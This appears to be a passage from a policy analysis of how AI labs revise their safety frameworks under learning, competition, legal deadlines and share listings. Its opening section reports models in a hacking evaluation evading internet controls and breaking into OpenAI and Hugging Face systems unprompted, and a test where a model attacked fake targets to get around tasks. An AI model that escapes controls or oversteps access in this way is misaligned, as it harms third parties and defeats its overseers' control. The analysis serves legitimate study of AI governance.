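OpenAI's response to Astra went in the opposite direction. It followed a July 2026 security incident that OpenAI called a "warning shot." The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. The main model involved was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was not involved.

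OpenAI first paused use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it warned about Astra and paused some work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

On 18 August, OpenAI revealed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, this costly monitoring covers all tool use. If the system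 raises its most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI plans to rewrite the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and release. So far it has tightened its practice but not its published rules. Until the new version appears, outsiders can't check which of the new safeguards the company will commit to keeping.

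The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

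### Learning and reputation in the Astra case

The best evidence for learning is how closely the new rules match what went wrong. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. The new rules require it to monitor those too. Using the records from July, OpenAI found that its new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

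OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave the same way. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and fake targets they could attack to get around the tasks. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. These results gave the company a reason, which it did not have in July, to resume work. But OpenAI designed the tests and ran them while preparing to release the model.

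The timing fits learning less well. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access and messages between models in late May, almost two months before the company disclosed its part in the incident, but OpenAI did not impose the new rules then. According to OpenAI, the people who led its first response in early July did not know how significant those signs were. If so, the company had information that the people who could act on it lacked. A critic could equally say that OpenAI acted once the public was watching.

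Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that some outside AI safety experts saw the incident itself as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not place the model behind the incident at that level and waited for its own tests of Astra.

OpenAI's reputation gave it a commercial reason to tighten. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and that the company promised a full technical report. A company that sells software to businesses can lose customers if its models have attacked another firm, and one that hopes to go public must also reassure investors. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who saw the disclosure as "a PR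 announcement first and a mea culpa second." The Critical label may even have helped sales, since security teams could infer from it that Astra was the most capable hacking model OpenAI had built.

Competition made the pause more useful to OpenAI but also raised its commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. This gave OpenAI a reason to show that it was at least as careful. But neither company was stopping, so OpenAI also had a reason to get back to work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expressed doubt that the pause would last under commercial pressure.

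Learning and reputation probably both contributed to the new monitoring, and either may have been enough to produce it. Suppose that before July, monitoring every evaluation was worth 7 to OpenAI and cost 8. The incident showed that the danger was greater than OpenAI had thought, which might have raised the value of monitoring to 10. It also meant that OpenAI would lose customers if it visibly did nothing, which might have reduced the net cost of monitoring to 6. Either change alone would have led the company to adopt the rule. If these numbers are roughly right, the monitoring should survive after the bad publicity fades, because the evidence of danger would still justify it.

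The length of the pause is harder to explain. OpenAI said it kept its larger runs on hold while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment, and restarted the biggest run once those standards were in place. It therefore had to decide how much protection was enough while each extra day of waiting delayed its research. It may have stopped adding requirements because the remaining risk was small, or because a longer delay would have set its research back too far. The restart on 28 August is consistent with both explanations.

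## Rival launches: a competitor's model changes the added risk and the cost of waiting

A company may also want to revise its rules because a rival has released a model, even if its own model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer has the only model that can help people make a biological weapon, and releasing it without safeguards would add 10 units of risk to the world. Then a rival releases a similar model with few safeguards, which adds 8 of those units. The developer's own release would now add only 2. Those 2 units are the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what rivals' models already make possible.

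The same launch also takes customers from any developer that waits. Suppose a safeguard would remove all of the risk that a developer's release adds. Before the rival's launch, the safeguard is worth 10 and costs 8, so the developer keeps it. Afterwards it is worth only 2 because the release adds less risk, and its cost might rise to 12 because impatient customers can now go to the rival. Either change alone would be enough for the developer to revise its policy and drop the safeguard.

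A rival's launch lowers the added risk less if the rival guards its model well. Suppose 10% of attackers can get past the rival's filters and 10% could get past the developer's. If the two sets of filters fail independently, 19% can get past at least one (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The second release therefore adds 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 10 added by the first. A well-guarded rival model gives a company a commercial reason to loosen its rules but very little safety reason, because it raises the cost of waiting and barely lowers the added risk.

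Several frameworks have a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The clause does not apply if the rival's safeguards are comparable.

### How Anthropic's clause grew

Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in its first policy. It accepted that a model might later need less protection if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not treat other companies' language models as a reason to reduce protection, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

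Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly broadened the exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it said, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, and Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments first.

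The changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes, and this is not one of them. Anthropic's published review of its first year under the policy lists four ways it had fallen short, all concerning how it tested its models. Anthropic may have had good reasons for abandoning a principle it had stated a year earlier, but neither document gives any, so outsiders have no stated lesson to examine. Version 2.1, issued the following March, kept the clause word for word.

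As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out three situations, the first two of which concern a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

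- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

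Under the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but this is not a commitment.

The July 2026 rewording of the threshold for automated research also affects these promises, because Anthropic now uses that threshold to define "highly capable". If AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles slow it by as much, the overall pace of progress stays constant. Under the new wording, the model has then not crossed the threshold, and the first two promises do not yet apply.

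### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause that applies when a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, publicly announces the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this. The clause still matters because OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

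Critics saw the clause as a concession to the market. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable to the clause, though it calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety. It expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but says a promise to announce the change is better than no promise. It adds that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

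However, rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and their known safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement, so a rival's launch could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without changing its written requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it where necessary.

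Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate clause for competitors, but it routinely considers them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For models that people could misuse, it says the marginal risk of a release is "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The company may also judge its security adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. Neither comparison requires the company to be more protective than its rivals.

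OpenAI and Anthropic have also used fixed baselines, which limit what a rival's launch can change. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's version 2.0 used a similar baseline, the online resources of 2023. Under such a baseline, the model in the opening example still poses 10 units of risk after the rival's launch, so the company has to acknowledge that the model is dangerous. A competitor clause then lets the company count only 2 of those units when it decides how much protection the model needs.

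### Which conditions would restrain a purely commercial company

A condition helps outsiders most if they can check it and if it would stop a company that cared only about money. Few of the conditions meet both requirements.

| Clause | Condition | Can an outsider check it? | Would it restrain a purely commercial company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic consults governments | Partly, because governments would know | Yes, because an ordinary launch does not qualify |
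| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Partly, if the rival has released its model | A little, but "soon" leaves room for a convenient forecast |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | The acknowledgement, yes; the effort, only roughly | A little, because the acknowledgement is awkward |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Overall risk does not rise meaningfully | No, because OpenAI makes the estimate | Hardly |
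| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI announces the change | Yes, but an unannounced change is hard to detect | Yes, if customers or regulators care |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Partly, if OpenAI shares enough information | Yes, but only down to just above the rival's level |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, so Anthropic must delay | Rarely, because competitors keep their plans secret | Hardly, because any doubt removes the duty |
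| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence shows that all close competitors are safe, so Anthropic must match them | Rarely, for the same reason | Hardly, because one careless competitor removes the duty |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Partly, by testing those models | Hardly, because one such model may be enough |

Of a policy's conditions, outsiders can most easily check promises to announce something. They find it much harder to check an estimate of marginal risk, which the company has a commercial reason to make low. GovAI raises this problem with Anthropic's old clause. If Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and then used the clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Commercial pressure would then have affected the risk estimate as well as the decision about pausing.

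Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure about its competitors, because it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence. Under version 2, Anthropic needed grounds for lowering its safeguards, so they stayed in place when it lacked information. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of the situations applies. A company that wanted to avoid delays would have little reason to find out more.

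Anthropic has added a check for cases where marginal risk matters most. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its public risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If its small share of the risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outsiders can then examine the reasoning and the Trust can refuse approval, though the check's value depends on whether the Trust would ever do so.

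OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's has a gap at the highest risk level. The April 2025 framework does not specify safeguards for Critical models, but requires the company to halt development until it has specified them. If OpenAI loosened its requirements for such a model in response to a rival's launch, outsiders would have no published standard to measure the change against.

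### When a lost lead counts as a safety cost

In its main argument for version 3.0, Anthropic treats a developer's commercial losses as a safety problem as well as a financial one. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the argument relies on a forecast.

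The earlier model can include this belief. Let k be the harm to safety that the company expects from each unit of commercial cost, for example because it will have less money for research and less influence over other developers. A company that cares only about safety will then keep a requirement as long as

p × h × L ≥ k × c

If k is 1, this is the same rule as before. A company that cares about both safety and money will make the same decision, at every level of risk and cost, as one that values money only as a means to safety. If the requirement is worth 10 and a rival's launch raises its cost from 8 to 12, both will drop it. More information about p and c would not help an outsider tell the two companies apart.

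In this case the company has loosened its rule because of commercial pressure, even if its only motive was safety, since the change in the cost of waiting caused the revision. But k can change too. A company may come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that its place at the frontier matters more than it had thought. It has then learned something, and may loosen a rule even when neither the danger nor the market has changed.

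The obvious objection is that this argument can justify any loosening. If a requirement is worth 10 and costs 8, any k above 1.25 is enough to reject it, and some value of k will do the same for every requirement that costs anything. Tests of the model don't measure k, and the people who estimate it work for a company that earns more if the estimate is high. Every developer can also believe that its lead protects the world because it is more careful than its rivals, though this can't be true of all of them.

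But the argument can be true even though it is easy to abuse. GovAI considers the collective-action problem real and largely agrees with Anthropic's justification. A company that takes the argument seriously also has to accept its limits, because its lead makes the world safer only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. Each time the company loosens its policy, it narrows that difference and so lowers k. If it is no more careful than its rivals, it can't count losing its lead as a loss to safety.

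The argument also doesn't justify skipping precautions that hardly slow a company down. GovAI suggests several that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. And if competition makes restraint unsafe, the company should push hard for rules that bind everyone. GovAI thinks Anthropic has done less of this than its own reasoning implies it should, though it acknowledges that the political environment is difficult.

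Anthropic's argument also assumes that its competitors and governments would carry on much as before if it paused. GovAI points out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. If so, losing some revenue could make the world safer, and k could even be negative.

I think the reply refutes the claim that the argument justifies *any* loosening, but it doesn't help an outsider much in judging a particular one. The outsider would need to know roughly how much safety the company thinks its lead provides, and version 3.0 asserts that a lead provides some but doesn't estimate how much.

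### What happens if every company reasons this way

Suppose four companies each refuse to add more than 3 units of risk with a single release. The first company's model adds 3. The second company's model is stronger and would have added 6 on its own, but 3 of those units are already present, so it adds 3. The third and fourth companies' models would have added 9 and 12 on their own, but each adds only 3 to the risk already present. All four companies have calculated correctly and kept to their limit, but the total risk is now 12, which none would have accepted from a single release. The first company can now release a model as dangerous as the fourth's and say that it adds almost no risk.

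Anthropic's original refusal to count other companies' models would have prevented this. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents part of it, because the least careful developer could never use the clause. If every developer had the same rule, none could loosen its safeguards below those of the least careful one. But the total risk could still grow as the models became more capable. Anthropic's current policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk. In the example, the public would learn about the 12 units, but the policy would not stop any of the releases.

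Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a collective-action problem because one company's protections lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them. This is a sound reason to want common standards, but each company can also cite the others' weak security as a reason not to pay for better security itself.

Competitors can also lead each other to strengthen their rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. GovAI hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's new risk reports, but fears they will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the same transparency. Critics could accuse a company that did so of matching a competitor's lower costs, even if it said it had learned from Anthropic's experience.

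## Legal deadlines, government demands and stock listings: dates set from outside

Sometimes a summit, a new law or a government ultimatum sets a date from outside the company. That date affects when the company revises its framework, whatever its reason for revising. Each revision takes drafting, legal review and often board approval, so it makes sense to save up changes and publish them together.

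Suppose that over a year a company's researchers find six faults in its policy, and its product managers ask for six concessions. If the company published each change as soon as it was ready, an outsider could compare it with what else happened that week. If all twelve changes come out together just before a deadline, an outsider can't tell from the date which were lessons and which were concessions. The deadline explains when the company published, but not why it weakened a particular clause.

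A date set from outside removes the suspicion that the company timed its revision to suit a product launch, but the company still decides which of the saved-up changes to include.

### The summit deadline of February 2025

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs that month. METR's survey of such policies covered three companies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. The deadline is enough to explain why six companies published in the same month, and it is very unlikely that they all made the same discovery about AI risk in that month or that their markets all changed at once.

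The deadline had less effect on what the policies contained. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in only seven. The first draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That article draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies. xAI's fuller version came in August, six months late.

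Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework six days before the summit. It had already had a framework for nine months, so the Seoul promise didn't require another. It may have wanted something new to show in Paris, or used the summit as a date to finish by. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also had policies already, revised theirs seven and nine weeks after the summit. A deadline therefore strongly affects companies without a policy, but its effect on companies that already have one is much less predictable.

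### The European, Californian and New York laws

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. It set 2 August 2026 as the date for the European Commission to start enforcing those duties with fines. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and attach a changelog to every update, explaining how and why the text changed.

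California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The annual review also gives companies an externally set date around which they can group their changes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. State laws like these may not last. Gallagher notes that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws.

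If these laws had driven changes to the voluntary frameworks, one might expect revisions to cluster around the dates. The table compares each date with the nearest of the twelve revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Outside date | Nearest revision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | 6 days before |
| EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | 51 days after |
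| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | 54 days after |
| EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | 25 days before |

A day picked at random between the first and last of those revisions is about 25 days from the nearest one, on average. The three legal dates were therefore no closer to a revision than chance would suggest. Three dates are too few to prove much, and companies may prepare for a law months in advance. But the companies did produce other documents for the laws. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework about two months before EU enforcement was due to begin. (The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's document nine days after the enforcement date, but only the links to other articles had changed.)

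### Legal exposure: a third cause

A law can lead a company to weaken a promise even if neither its beliefs about risk nor its competitors' behaviour has changed. Once a regulator can enforce a promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to narrow it.

In the earlier example, a month of testing is worth 10 to a company and costs 8. Suppose a new law makes the company's written promise to do this testing enforceable. The company estimates a 20% chance that a regulator will find it in breach, perhaps because a test ran late or someone read a word differently, which would cost it 15 in fines, legal fees and bad publicity. The promise now has an expected cost of 0.2 × 15 = 3, so testing and promising together cost 11, more than the 10 they are worth.

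But testing on its own is still worth 10 and costs 8, so the company's best choice is to keep testing and delete the promise, unless making the promise in public earns it at least 3 in trust.

Legal exposure is easy to mistake for learning, because the company can truthfully say that it reviewed the policy and found the wording unclear, and for commercial pressure, because the company is avoiding an expense. But legal expense comes from making a promise, while commercial pressure makes the promise more expensive to keep. A revision made for legal reasons should therefore weaken the text but leave the company's practice much the same, while one made under commercial pressure should weaken the practice too. Outsiders can only partly check whether the practice has changed, using system cards, risk reports and outside reviews.

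The separate compliance documents fit this explanation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The company keeps its detailed commitments in a document it treats as voluntary and offers regulators a vague one. OpenAI has a different business and a different history with regulators but also keeps two documents, which suggests that the laws led both companies to do so. However, OpenAI may have copied the idea.

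Anthropic gives a more innocent reason for having two documents. It wants its voluntary policy to concentrate on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal duty. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. These are good reasons for separate documents, but they don't explain why the legally binding one should contain weaker commitments, since Anthropic could have restated the same safeguards in the law's terms.

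SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Anthropic would have been about $600 million. The European rules therefore give lawyers a much stronger reason for caution, although in California an official finding that a company broke its own safety policy could do far more damage than the fine.

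A dispute over an OpenAI model shows what lawyers might worry about. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Outside critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. If OpenAI now rewrites the clause to match its own reading, the edit will reflect what it learned about the old text confusing people, but it will also reduce OpenAI's legal risk and let it avoid an expensive safeguard.

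Legal exposure is a weaker explanation for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had put a separate SB 53 compliance document in place in December, before it gave up the promise to pause, so in its own view the law did not bind it to that promise. SB 53 still had some bearing on the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the compliance document had already dealt with most of Anthropic's exposure under the law.

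Because of these incentives, lawmakers who more strictly enforce promises that companies write themselves can lead them to promise less. Gallagher proposes that someone else write the standards, as an independent board does for accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, thinks it is an advantage that SB 53 doesn't prescribe content, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. The two views are partly compatible, because an expert body could update its standards faster than a legislature could. Until such a body exists, a company can comply fully with a framework that requires little of it.

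### The Pentagon's ultimatum and version 3.0

Governments can also set a deadline for a single company. On 24 February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it risked losing its defence business. Also on 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which ended its promise to pause.

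Some news reports covered the policy revision together with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which made the revision look like a concession. Others, including Semafor, attributed the change to competition between AI companies. Anthropic said the revision and the dispute were unrelated, and its announcement of version 3.0 does not mention the Pentagon.

Anthropic had been working on the revision for about a year, although the matching dates look suspicious. It had also settled at least one part before the ultimatum. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the original text of one goal to 19 February. The argument with the Pentagon could still have influenced the revision, because it had begun weeks earlier.

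The strength of a coincidence as evidence also depends on how many other events could have looked suspicious. Suppose twelve things happen to a large AI company each year that a critic could cite as a commercial motive, such as a rival's launch, a funding round or a contract dispute. If they fall at random, a release date chosen without regard to them has a 4% chance of falling within a week of one particular event, but about a 40% chance of falling within a week of at least one of the twelve. The 4% figure applies if a critic predicted in January that Anthropic would give way to the Pentagon, which makes the coincidence strong evidence, but if the critic would have blamed whichever event was nearest, the figure is 40% and the coincidence means little.

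The content of the demand is more informative than the date. The Pentagon wanted to decide how the military could use Claude. The promise to pause concerned when Anthropic could train and release new models, so dropping it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Two days after the ultimatum, Amodei publicly refused the demand. A company trying to appease the government would more likely have accepted it.

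The ultimatum could still have contributed indirectly to the decision to drop the promise to pause, because a company about to lose government contracts has more reason to protect its other revenue, which such a promise puts at risk. Dated drafts could test this. If a draft from the previous autumn had already dropped the promise, the ultimatum could have affected at most the wording or the publication date.

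### What Anthropic declared before its share offering

A stock listing is part legal process and part sale, and takes months. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for listings in June 2026, in the same fortnight that they released flagship models and published papers calling for a global slowdown, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November in an offering that raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

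Investors and critics had expected the listing for even longer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended version 3.0 in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In February, a commenter on the post objected that Amodei would become a billionaire when the company went public. Almost every change Anthropic made to its policy in 2026 therefore happened "before the listing", so that description is nearly useless as evidence of a motive.

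In November, on the eve of the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had decided that it had met the policy's existing threshold for AI that automates AI research, which did not involve revising the policy.

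Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, models improve by a factor of 9 (3 × 3) that year, and two years' progress in one year would improve them by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

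Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's statements changed over two weeks.

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October, first public filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | It might "imminently" meet the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
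| 9 November, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of Anthropic's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. So for at least two days, the only public notice that Anthropic had met one of its most important thresholds was a paragraph in a document for investors.

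New information about risk arrived in the same two weeks. In August, Anthropic had reported a less than twofold acceleration. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, argued from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

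With an estimate that close to the line, a small amount of new evidence could honestly have changed Anthropic's mind. But outsiders can't see what the evidence was. Anthropic based its decision on forecasts, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers speed up.

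The decision burdened Anthropic less than one might expect. At this threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results, but not a halt. Anthropic had also just finished one of the planned measures, on 6 October, almost three months early. This was an internal system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, which outperforms the outsiders it pays to look for them.

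Some of the policy's stricter rules may not apply yet either. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and it has said that no model has done so yet. Its promise to delay applies only if it clearly has the lead.

### Disclosure duties and investor interest

US securities law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus, the document describing the shares on offer, leaves out or misstates an important fact. This gives a company a reason to admit to a danger sooner. Suppose Anthropic saw a 40% chance that it had crossed its threshold, and expected to lose 50 in lawsuits if it said nothing and investors later found out. Silence would have an expected cost of 20, so Anthropic would disclose the possibility if doing so cost 5 in lost sales and bad publicity. A company with the same beliefs but no prospectus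 might wait until it was sure.

Legal exposure therefore encourages a company to promise less in its safety policy and to warn more in its prospectus. METR's reviews would have strengthened the incentive to warn, because after 5 November investors could have pointed to a public document that Anthropic had ignored.

The effect of wanting to sell shares is harder to judge. Investors may dislike a threshold that brings extra safeguards and possible delays, which gives a company a reason to keep quiet about it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors of such a backlash over its stance on safety. But this threshold also measures how fast the company is improving its product. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic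 tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who accepts this plan would see meeting the threshold as good news. Similarly, TechCrunch described such a filing as both disclosure and marketing, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further and accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as their competitive advantage.

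Readers also disagree about the filing's tone. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called the warnings some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They disagree because they use different standards. The warnings are extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what many AI safety researchers believe.

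The declaration of 10 November therefore fits new evidence, legal caution and salesmanship about equally well. The amendment of 2 November is a little more revealing, because Anthropic admitted in it that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. That admission doesn't help sell shares, so honesty or legal caution explains it better than marketing does. The amendment's date is less revealing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used the same amendment to add its third-quarter results, so the safety text may have come out that Monday because the accounts were ready.

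What Anthropic does next will be more informative. It warned in the 2 November amendment that it may rewrite the policy, so anyone who bought shares after that will find it harder to argue in court that a later revision, whether stricter or looser, took them by surprise.

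## What companies learn by running a policy, and how pressure shapes it

The same experience can also involve both learning and commercial pressure. By running a safety policy, a company learns how burdensome it is to follow, including how many people the tests occupy, which filters annoy customers and which requirements nobody can meet. Pressure can also act earlier, by influencing what the company concludes from its tests, so even a sincere belief about risk may partly reflect the commercial consequences of holding it.

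### Tests that finished three days late

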